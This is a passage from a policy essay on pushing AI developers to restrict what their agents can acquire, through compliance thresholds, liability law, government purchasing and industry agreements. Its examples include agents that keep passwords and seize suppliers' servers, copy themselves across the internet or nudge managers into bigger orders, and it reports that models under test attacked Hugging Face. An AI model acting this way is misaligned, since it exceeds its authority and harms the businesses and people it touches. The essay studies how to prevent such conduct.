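A threshold can also discourage growth. A company just under the threshold that would owe $20 million a year if it crossed may prefer to stay below it, or to license its model to a partner that is also below it. Counting affiliates together, as the FRONTIER Act does, prevents a company from avoiding the threshold by splitting in two, but it doesn't prevent licensing between companies with separate owners.

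The FRONTIER Act's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending would also be hard to correct, because the Under Secretary could raise them but not lower them. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress for a new law to lower the computing threshold. A better clause would allow the Under Secretary to change the thresholds in either direction after giving notice.

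Lowering the fixed cost of compliance would help small companies without leaving gaps in the mandate. Carmakers could buy catalytic converters from suppliers or from one another instead of each inventing their own. In 1977 Congress also loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides, without waiving it, for two model years for companies that made fewer than 300,000 cars a year, depended on technology bought from other manufacturers, and lacked the means to develop their own. A government could similarly spare AI companies from each developing their own agent controls by paying for a standard set and publishing it free of charge. If that cut the cost of compliance from $20 million to $2 million, a company with $100 million in revenue would spend 2% of its revenue on compliance instead of 20%, and the case for exempting it would be much weaker.

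Strict rules do not always favour the largest companies. Honda was far smaller than General Motors in 1972, and the emission limits gave it a chance to show that its engine was better. A small developer whose agents already work well under tight limits could welcome a mandate that its bigger rivals would struggle to meet.

Anthropic's leaked draft suggests that capture through weak rules deserves at least as much attention as capture through rules that hurt rivals. Its critics complained that it was too easy on the largest developers, not that it would crush start-ups. They objected that evaluators would certify themselves, the government would have to go to court, and developers would have fewer state laws to obey. A company that wants to look responsible can gain more from a weak rule that binds everyone than from a strict one that hurts its rivals. Legislators can judge a company's proposal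 by asking what the company would have to change about its own products if the proposal passed. If it would have to change nothing, the bill may still equalize costs between companies, but only because none of them would bear any.

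## Using liability to make unrestricted AI cost more

A legislature that doesn't know which restrictions work can make developers pay for the harm their agents do and let each developer choose its own restrictions. One developer might use expiring passwords, while another might find a cheaper way to keep its purchasing agent out of a supplier's account after an order arrives.

In the hypothetical market of two developers, each gains $25 million a year by leaving its agents unrestricted. A developer that expects to pay victims $30 million a year will find it cheaper to restrict its agents, whatever its rival does. If it expects to pay only $10 million, it will leave them unrestricted, even though the harm is twice the $5 million cost of the restriction. If the seller of an unrestricted agent raises its prices to cover lawsuits, some of the customers it attracted may go back to its rival, which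 would reduce its gain from leaving the agent unrestricted.

### What a victim has to prove

Suppose an agent keeps a supplier's password after an order and later uses it to take over the supplier's servers, causing $3 million in losses. The supplier's chances in court depend on which of three rules applies.

| Rule | What the supplier must prove | Does the developer pay if it used expiring passwords and the agent got around them? |
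|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer took less than reasonable care, and this caused the loss | Probably not |
| Strict liability | The agent caused the loss | Yes |
| Product-defect liability | The agent was defective, and the defect caused the loss | Only if the design was still unsafe, for example because a better one was available |

If a court applying negligence accepts expiring passwords as reasonable care, it in effect sets a minimum for the whole industry, and developers that meet it owe nothing for the accidents that still happen. Under strict liability they pay for those accidents too, so they have a reason to look for better controls and to withdraw an agent that does more harm than it is worth. The Harvard law professor Steven Shavell makes this distinction in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), noting that negligence can lead careful companies to do too much of a risky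 activity.

### Tugs without radios

A developer sued for negligence may argue that no other company restricts its agents either. An American appeals court heard a similar defence from the owner of two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, which were towing coal barges to New York in March 1928. The tugs passed a sheltered anchorage at the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, and a gale then sank the last barge in each tow.

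The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter at the breakwater. The masters of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* missed the forecasts because the radios they had bought themselves were out of order. The owner hadn't supplied radios, and only one towing line on the coast supplied them.

In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) held the owner liable anyway. He reasoned that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must decide what care requires. Hand didn't need so broad a principle to decide the case. He found that tug owners had no settled custom, since some tugs had radios and others didn't, and he was content to say that the owners who thought radios necessary were right.

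That narrower reasoning could reduce the competitive penalty for AI developers. Once one developer uses expiring passwords, anyone harmed by a rival's agent can cite them as evidence that the precaution was practical. The first developer to adopt a restriction therefore increases the legal risk for those that don't. But developers who understand this might prefer that nobody adopts one first.

A radio was cheap and didn't slow the tug down, whereas a power restriction can slow customers down and cost them money. Hand proposed a test for such precautions in a 1947 case about another barge. Under this test, a company is careless if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss.

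### Companies that cannot pay

Suppose an unrestricted agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm, and a restriction that costs $1.5 million a year would remove the risk. The restriction is worth buying because it prevents an expected $2 million of harm a year, and a developer that could pay the full $2 billion would buy it.

A developer that can pay only $500 million would leave the restriction out. It can lose no more than that however large the judgment, so its expected payment is $0.5 million a year. Leaving the restriction out saves it $1 million a year and lets it sell the agent that customers prefer. Liability therefore leaves a wealthy developer with a competitive penalty against any rival with few assets, including a thinly funded subsidiary of a larger company.

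Shavell calls such a company "judgment proof". He finds the problem somewhat milder under negligence, because a company that takes proper care escapes liability. If the restriction cut the yearly risk to 1 in 5,000 instead of removing it, a company would need $1.5 billion in assets to find the restriction worthwhile under negligence and about $1.9 billion under strict liability.

One remedy is to require every developer to insure against the full $2 billion. The table leaves out the insurer's own costs and profit.

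| Developer | Yearly cost of leaving out the $1.5 million restriction | Does it restrict? |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay $2 billion, no insurance | $2 million | Yes |
| Can pay $500 million, no insurance | $0.5 million | No |
| Can pay $500 million, full insurance, and the insurer can check the restriction | $2 million in premiums | Yes |
| Can pay $500 million, full insurance, but the insurer cannot check | Nothing, because the premium is $2 million either way | No |

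Compulsory insurance can therefore weaken a developer's incentive to take care when the insurer can't check its controls. The uninsured developer had $500 million of its own at stake, but once such an insurer covers it in full, it has no financial reason to be careful. To check an AI agent's controls, the insurer would need to read records of the agent's actions and test the spending cap on the running product. A law that makes insurance compulsory should also give insurers that access.

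The law could instead allow only companies with a minimum level of assets to operate. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), Shavell shows that in his model the best minimum is always lower than the full harm. In the example above, $1.5 billion is enough to make the restriction worth buying. But the requirement would also shut out useful companies, such as a start-up that owns almost nothing but whose agents are worth $10 million a year to customers and cause $2 million a year in expected harm.

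Shavell assumes that companies can change how likely an accident is but not how large. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, examine the case where companies can change only the size, and find that the best policy may be to ban anyone who can't pay for the harm in full. Power restrictions can reduce both the likelihood and the size of an accident. For example, a password that expires makes a break-in less likely, and a spending cap limits the loss.

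Shavell also considers making a parent company or business partner liable if it has money and can control the company that does the harm. For AI, that could be a large deployer or an investor with a say in how the developer is run. Direct safety rules, such as a statutory power restriction, work even when the company is too poor to pay damages, but the regulator has to know what to require. He suspects that a combination of remedies would work best.

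### Gabriel Weil's punitive damages

No insurer would cover the worst accidents feared from AI. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm would come from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. In Noema magazine, he gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the harm could be even greater.

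*Your AI Breaks It?* proposes strict liability for frontier AI, which it compares to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. People who do these things must pay for injuries to others even if they took reasonable precautions. It also proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, so that developers pay for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it.

Suppose an agent seizes thousands of servers and costs their owners $100 million before engineers stop it. Experts persuade the court that releasing the agent also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster is $1 billion, so the court could order the developer to pay $100 million in compensation and $1 billion in punitive damages. If only one such release in ten led to a visible accident, the punitive award would have to be $10 billion for developers to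 expect, before release, to pay for the whole risk.

Few developers could pay that either. Weil's proposals therefore include compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) notice of his February talk.

Punitive damages would apply only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk. They would probably apply if an agent seized servers, because better control over its access would reduce both risks, but probably not if it ordered 2,000 chairs instead of 200.

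Weil concedes that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the large ones. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he also accepts that liability works poorly for catastrophes that give no warning. Liability also could not sensibly make one company pay because its progress pushed rivals to move faster and take less care, which is a serious gap if competition is a main source of the danger.

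American law would have to change for his plan to work. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two obstacles: victims usually have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only within narrow limits. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The $1 billion and $10 billion awards in the example are ten and a hundred times the compensation.

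### Anthony Aguirre's three properties

Weil would apply strict liability to frontier AI in general. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, would reserve it for systems that are at once autonomous, general and intelligent. A system is autonomous if it can take many steps in the real world without much human oversight, general if it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody trained it for, and intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

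For these systems, Aguirre wants liability to be both strict and "joint and several". A victim could recover the whole loss from any company responsible for the system, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

A system that lacks one of the properties would face only the ordinary rules, which in the United States generally require proof of fault. A self-driving car, for example, would face only these rules because it is autonomous but narrow. Developers could also qualify for lighter treatment by using little enough computing power to train and run a model, or by showing that it is safe and controllable. To use most of these exemptions, a developer would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument backed by evidence, to a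 government agency or an agency-approved auditor.

The strictest rule would probably cover most of the agents that businesses want to buy. Aguirre's examples of strong intelligence include o3, which OpenAI released in 2025. A power restriction wouldn't automatically exempt an agent. A purchasing agent that asks for approval before opening an account is still general and intelligent, and it becomes fully autonomous if somebody turns off the approval screen.

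A legislature could fill this gap by exempting agents once an inspector has tested their spending caps and access limits on the running product. Restricted agents would then cost less to insure and defend in court, which would offset some of their disadvantage with customers. The exemption should end if the developer or deployer removes the controls. It should also leave negligence law in place, so that victims can still seek compensation when the inspector has missed a fault.

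### Causation, delay and unpredictable awards

It may be hard to prove who caused the harm. When an agent takes over a supplier's servers, the developer can blame the deployer that gave it the password, the deployer can blame the model, and both can blame an unknown hacker. Joint and several liability spares the supplier from dividing the blame between the two companies. A court could also presume that the agent caused the loss if the company running it can't produce records of what it did. These rules work less well when an agent does harm by influencing people. If it nudges thousands of managers into approving slightly larger orders, each may lose too little to sue, and few could prove why they agreed.

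Courts are also slow. The barges sank in March 1928, and Hand decided the appeal in July 1932. A developer can replace its models many times in four years. If it values money due in a year at 10% less than money today, a $2 billion payment four years away is worth about $1.31 billion. The expected cost in the earlier example then falls from $2 million to $1.31 million a year, and the $1.5 million restriction costs more than it saves.

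Courts can offset the delay in payment by adding interest from the date of the harm. Insurance makes the developer pay earlier, because premiums are due before any accident. Neither measure stops a dangerous agent while it is running, so victims also need to be able to ask a judge for an immediate order to stop it. Aguirre's proposal includes such orders for AI development that endangers the public.

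Awards can vary widely between juries, and the estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster would be especially easy to dispute. A developer that fears an excessive award may abandon a useful product, while one that expects a lenient jury may restrict its AI too little. An insurer that covers many developers can average out some of this variation. A statute could also set a formula for punitive damages, though somebody would still have to estimate the risk.

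Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung conclude that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* because he thinks liability directly addresses the central policy problem of frontier AI. For power restrictions, the usefulness of liability probably depends on the harm. It suits leaked passwords and unauthorised purchases, where the victim is known and the company can pay. It is a poor substitute for a direct ban on agents that copy themselves across the internet, since the first accident might be too large for anyone to compensate. Aguirre also thinks that preventing large-scale harm will ultimately require regulation.

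### European law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer pay for harm from defects even if it was careful. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026.

According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), a company that sells software under its own name counts as a manufacturer. A company that substantially changes someone else's product without the original maker's control can also count as one. A deployer that puts its brand on an AI purchasing agent therefore can't redirect every claim to the developer. Manufacturers may also have to pay for harm from faulty updates or missing security updates while they control the software. Free, open-source software is exempt if its makers develop and supply it outside any business activity.

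The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. It can also order a company to present its evidence in an understandable form. A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time of release, although Finland will not allow this defence. A developer might try this defence when an agent acquires power in a new way, but each published incident makes it less convincing.

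Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that countries may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive unless it expressly allows them to. The directive therefore comes close to a uniform mandate within the EU, although countries have been slow to adopt it. In August, Reed Smith counted three of the 27 that had finished adopting it and 12 that had drafts. Germany published its law in October, but Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December, and an update after that date can bring an older product under them.

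The directive's main weakness for power restrictions is the kind of harm it covers. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) reports that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves the customer to bear its agent's losses. The directive also excludes damage to property or data used only for business. The supplier that lost $3 million could not claim under it, and neither could Hugging Face, which was attacked by models that OpenAI was still testing.

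The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, might have helped some of these victims by making it easier to prove fault and causation in claims under national negligence law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how the agent incidents of 2026 have revived the debate over liability, including for harm that models do during testing.

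Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament called in October for a new AI liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wanted it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But the Act mainly sets duties and fines, and a fine doesn't repay a company whose servers an AI agent has taken over. OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. This would presumably cover both OpenAI and its closest rivals, so it needn't put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

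### American bills and cases

In the United States, people harmed by AI rely mostly on state negligence and product-liability law. The best-known case so far concerns a chatbot rather than an agent that gained power. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product-liability claims proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

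Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. They can still dispute that the system caused the harm or that the harm was foreseeable.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let victims sue over defective designs or missing warnings. Developers would then face similar liability in every state, though victims would still have to show what was wrong with the design. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators from both parties have also called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, partly to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

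The Senate draft that Stan describes would create a duty of care, but it would also override state AI laws. The draft should state clearly that victims can still sue under state negligence and product liability law. Otherwise, a developer that left out a restriction might owe nothing to the people its agents harmed and face only federal penalties.

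## Using government purchasing

A government that can't pass a statute can still choose which AI agents its own offices buy. If it buys only power-restricted agents, a developer that sells unrestricted ones breaks no law but loses the government as a customer. The government can also pay a developer to build the first spending caps and approval screens, which the developer can then offer to other customers at little extra cost. Private companies may copy the government's specification because it saves them from writing their own.

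The contracts have to be large to get both developers to restrict their agents. In the hypothetical market, each of the two earns $100 million a year. If only one restricts its agents, it spends $5 million doing so and loses $20 million in sales to its rival. Suppose the government offers new contracts only to developers that restrict all their agents, and those that qualify share the profit equally. One developer will restrict its agents if the contracts yield more than $25 million a year in profit, but the other will follow only if they yield more than $50 million. At $40 million, the developer that restricts earns $115 million, while its rival earns $120 million by selling unrestricted agents to private customers.

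The policy will also do little for private customers if a developer can cheaply make two versions of its product. A carmaker needs new parts, crash tests and space on the assembly line for a second version, but an AI company may need only a setting that turns off the approval screen for everyone except the government. The company could then win government contracts without losing any private sales, and it would have no reason to restrict the agents it sells to anyone else.

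The buyer also needs a specification it can test. A contract for "responsible" agents favours the seller with the best marketing. If the contract instead requires agents to hold no working passwords a day after finishing a job, a purchasing officer can reject the ones that fail.

### Airbags

In the early 1980s, no American carmaker offered airbags. In 1983 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety agency, began two programmes to show that airbags worked on the road. According to NHTSA, it joined the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys cars for federal agencies, in ordering 5,000 Ford Tempos of the 1985 model year with driver's airbags. Ford was the only bidder. The Defense Department bought another 300, and NHTSA supported fitting airbags to 539 state police cars. In 1987 GSA ordered 1,500 more Fords for $12 million, or $8,000 each,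 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* (1987).

By July 1987 the two fleets had travelled more than 200 million miles. *Occupant Injury Patterns in Crashes with Airbag Equipped Government Sponsored Cars* covers 112 crashes in which an airbag inflated. Of the drivers, 103 had minor injuries or none, six had moderate injuries and three had serious ones. NHTSA later counted 167 such crashes and knew of no airbag that had failed to inflate as designed. Two airbags had gone off without a crash, but neither hurt anyone. These figures are good evidence against the fear that airbags would fail or go off by themselves, though they don't show how the same drivers would have fared without airbags.

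Americans bought about 11 million new cars in 1985, so GSA's 5,000 were fewer than one in 2,000. The order was much too small to make other carmakers follow for fear of losing government business. But it gave Ford a reason to put an airbag into production, and Ford then offered it as an option to the public. The insurer Travelers ordered 600 of the cars for its own fleet.

It is hard to say how much the order contributed to the later spread of airbags, because a regulation arrived at almost the same time. In July 1984 the Transportation Secretary, Elizabeth Dole, signed a rule requiring driver's airbags or automatic seat belts in all new cars by 1989, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004). Chrysler made driver's airbags standard on six car lines in 1988, when that deadline was close, but carmakers could have met the rule with belts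 alone. Congress did not pass a law requiring airbags until 1991, and carmakers had until the late 1990s to comply. The 1984 rule made carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts, and the government fleets probably made it easier for them to choose airbags.

The purchase also raised the legal question of whether an agency may use its orders to promote a safety feature. The same question would come up with AI agents. Congress asked its auditor, GAO, to look into the projects. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) concluded that NHTSA could run them as research and development and could encourage other fleet owners to order cars with airbags.

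### Green buildings in California

Some California cities require their own new buildings, such as libraries and fire stations, to meet an environmental standard called LEED, but don't require this of private builders. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) examined whether private builders in those cities adopted the standard anyway.

In NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*, Simcoe and Toffel compared cities that required green public buildings with similar cities that didn't, using data that followed cities over time. A simpler comparison would be misleading, because residents who vote for green libraries may also want green offices. They found that the rules increased private use of LEED, and that local suppliers invested in professional expertise in green building.

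Supplier investment may account for much of the effect. An architect has little reason to learn the standard if no client asks for it, and a client is unlikely to ask if no local architect knows it. A city that orders a green library gives an architect a reason to learn, and private clients can then hire that architect. Government orders for power-restricted agents could similarly give the first inspectors experience in testing spending caps, and private companies could hire them afterwards.

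Outside reviewers certify each LEED building against a published list of points, so a private client can ask for the same certificate as the city without understanding the details. No certificate with that standing exists yet for restrictions on an agent's spending and passwords. A government would have to create one before other buyers could ask for it.

Private buyers also had their own reasons to want both products, since an airbag protects the driver who paid for it and a green building can have lower energy bills. A restriction such as a ban on AI agents copying themselves mostly protects people other than the buyer, so government orders may have little effect on private demand for it.

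### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government can use the same buying power against a developer that restricts its product. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks targets by itself. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its usage limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most limits but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

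On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

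The formal notice followed in early March. It was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under one of them, so Anthropic sued both there and in California on 9 March. The California court suspended the government's measures later that month, but in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the other law.

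The final ruling in the California order also conflicted with the D.C. Circuit's in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage or manipulation the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
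| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by two votes to one |

The different laws explain part of the conflict, but the judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the Pentagon's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

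On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided when Morse (2026) reviewed the petition on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*. He expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld was still in force, according to the latest reports available at the start of December.

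The Pentagon had a reasonable concern in the dispute, since an army can't plan an operation around a tool that may refuse to work, and few commanders would want to ask a supplier for permission. A Pentagon official said Anthropic had proposed that the military call the company in real time if it needed an exception. But Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the California court found that the two limits existed only in the contract. The Pentagon could also have dealt with the concern by buying from another company, which both sides agreed it was free to do.

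Anthropic's financial losses are a clearer example of a competitive penalty than most. One partner switched to a rival's model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic told the California court that the full measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had gone up. Anthropic made its forecast while seeking a court order, and the order it obtained in March prevented much of the loss.

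### Limits on uses and limits on acquisition

Anthropic's two conditions limited what a customer may do with Claude, while a power restriction limits what an agent may obtain or keep. The Pentagon could use a fully power-restricted agent to search millions of Americans' phone records, as long as an officer had authorised its access to them. An agent that the Pentagon never used for surveillance or weapons could still keep every password it received while ordering office furniture.

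Amodei raised one concern close to a power restriction when he warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But the Pentagon said it objected to a supplier having a veto over lawful operations, so the dispute is weak evidence of how the Pentagon would respond to limits on an agent's money, passwords or copies.

The appeals ruling could still work against power restrictions. The D.C. Circuit relied partly on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, noting that they had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The example the government raised in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An official could use the same reasoning against an AI agent that refuses to open an account during an emergency.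 CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

This risk is much smaller if the customer controls the restriction. When a government officer can approve the new account, the supplier has no veto, and the agent enforces the government's own limits. The risk is greatest for a developer that trains its model to refuse regardless of what the officer says. A statute requiring the same refusal from every developer would protect that developer, because the Pentagon would have no unrestricted supplier to turn to.

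### Current federal terms

Hegseth ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" term. In March, GSA published a draft clause for civilian agencies, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system for any lawful government purpose. The law firm Baker Botts explained that this would override suppliers' own safety policies. Under such a clause, a developer might be unable to insist that an agent ask before opening an account, even if all its private customers had accepted that condition.

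According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA's revised proposal in June drops that sweeping licence and gives a contractor written notice and time to fix a violation before GSA can end the contract for that reason. The new version mainly concerns how contractors protect government data when they use large language models, so a supplier could protect the data and still sell an agent that opens credit accounts without asking.

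Washington is more willing to exclude AI because of its origin. The March draft would have barred AI components that non-US entities make, develop or control. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in November the Republican chairmen of two House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work. American companies are adopting these models because they are cheap and work well, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report compares them to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

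The comparison is a good argument for setting purchasing rules early, before offices depend on products that the rules would exclude. But a model's origin is a poor guide to what an agent built on it can acquire. A ban on Chinese models would exclude one that runs behind strict spending caps and admit an American agent that has no caps. Origin is also harder to check than a spending cap, which an inspector can test without knowing who trained the model. The chairmen point out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

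### Terms for buying restricted agents

A purchasing rule could adapt the sample clause for a power restriction so that a government employee approves requests and can stop the agent. The supplier should not be able to refuse an exception or switch the agent off remotely. Military users would need the narrow exemptions already described, but the supplier shouldn't decide when they apply.

Before awarding a contract, the agency should give each competing agent the same jobs, such as buying 200 chairs and returning nine broken ones, and then list what each agent still controls. It should repeat the test without notice during the contract. A supplier whose agent keeps a password could have 30 days to fix the fault, as long as the agency cancels the password at once. If an agent copies itself without permission, the agency should stop using it immediately.

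Whether the rule covers an agent should depend on what the agent can acquire. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, suggested dividing AI uses into incidental, supporting and core, and applying GSA's clause only to core uses. That would spare many small suppliers some paperwork, but it is the wrong division for a power restriction, because even an incidental scheduling tool may have access to the department's bank account.

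Small suppliers need a different kind of help. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells document software to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that its AI provider follows every part of the March draft, but it has only a standard online agreement with that provider and no power to negotiate. GSA could instead test the main developers' models and controls itself and publish a list of those that pass. The small company could then build on any of them.

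The hardest contract term to write is one that affects what suppliers sell to other customers. Anthropic already makes separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security customers, so developers can manage two versions. To discourage separate versions, the government could require a supplier to turn on the same controls by default for all its business customers, who could then raise the limits themselves. But the California court held that Hegseth had no authority to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. A condition on a supplier's private sales might meet a similar objection, so Congress should authorise it explicitly. The condition would also discourage some suppliers from bidding, and the contracts would have to be large enough to make up for the private sales they might lose.

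The government should promise to buy a stated number of agents for several years, from at least two suppliers so that it doesn't depend on one. The terms should be the same for every bidder, and a developer that rejects them should lose only that contract. Agencies should also publish how many jobs the agents finished, how long employees spent on approvals and which restrictions failed. Private buyers deciding whether to copy the specification would then have some evidence of how it affects output and staff time, and of how well the restrictions hold.

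## Agreements among developers and the limits set by antitrust law

Developers could also agree on a power restriction without waiting for Congress or a large government order. They know which controls their agents can work with, and they can correct a bad clause at their next meeting. An agreement can also cover companies in several countries. Six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei called for a slower pace of development. By then the FRONTIER Act had been in committee for two months.

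No company has to join an agreement, and one that joins can break it in secret. In the hypothetical market, a developer earns $95 million if it and its rival both restrict their agents, but $120 million if it stays out or signs and then drops the restriction. Developers can also write an agreement that requires only what they already do, so everyone can sign it without changing their agents.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training their strongest models for six months, but nobody enforced the request. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that no company paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

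### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the disaster damaged the chemical industry's reputation. In 1988 the industry's American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Its codes covered pollution, plant safety, transport and emergency planning, and every member of the association had to accept them.

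For years the companies reported their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a member that ignored the codes, but it hadn't expelled anyone for that when Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They followed thousands of American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions each plant had to report to the government, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

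Members of the programme improved no faster than other companies, and by some measures improved more slowly. They also tended to pollute more than comparable non-members. Companies with poor records had the most to gain from the good reputation that came with membership, and neighbours and customers couldn't tell which members deserved it.

The comparison with outsiders matters because emissions were falling across the whole industry, so a member could truthfully announce a large reduction that would have happened without Responsible Care. The same could easily happen with AI agents. If signatories of an agreement report that their agents keep half as many passwords as last year, somebody should also count the passwords kept by other companies' agents.

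The study measured only routine emissions, but a programme could prevent accidents like the one at Bhopal without reducing daily pollution. The association later required its members to have outside auditors certify their management systems, so the results describe the programme in its weakest form, which most AI agreements so far resemble.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear utilities built a stronger system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Within a year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO worked. The title refers to the industry's belief that one more serious accident at any plant could turn the public against the whole industry.

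Every year or two, INPO sent a team that included engineers from other utilities to each plant to watch the operators at work and review the plant's records. INPO then graded the plant. It kept the reports from the public so that employees would speak openly, but once a year it met with the utilities' chief executives and showed them one another's grades. An executive with a bad grade had to face colleagues whose own plants might close if his had an accident.

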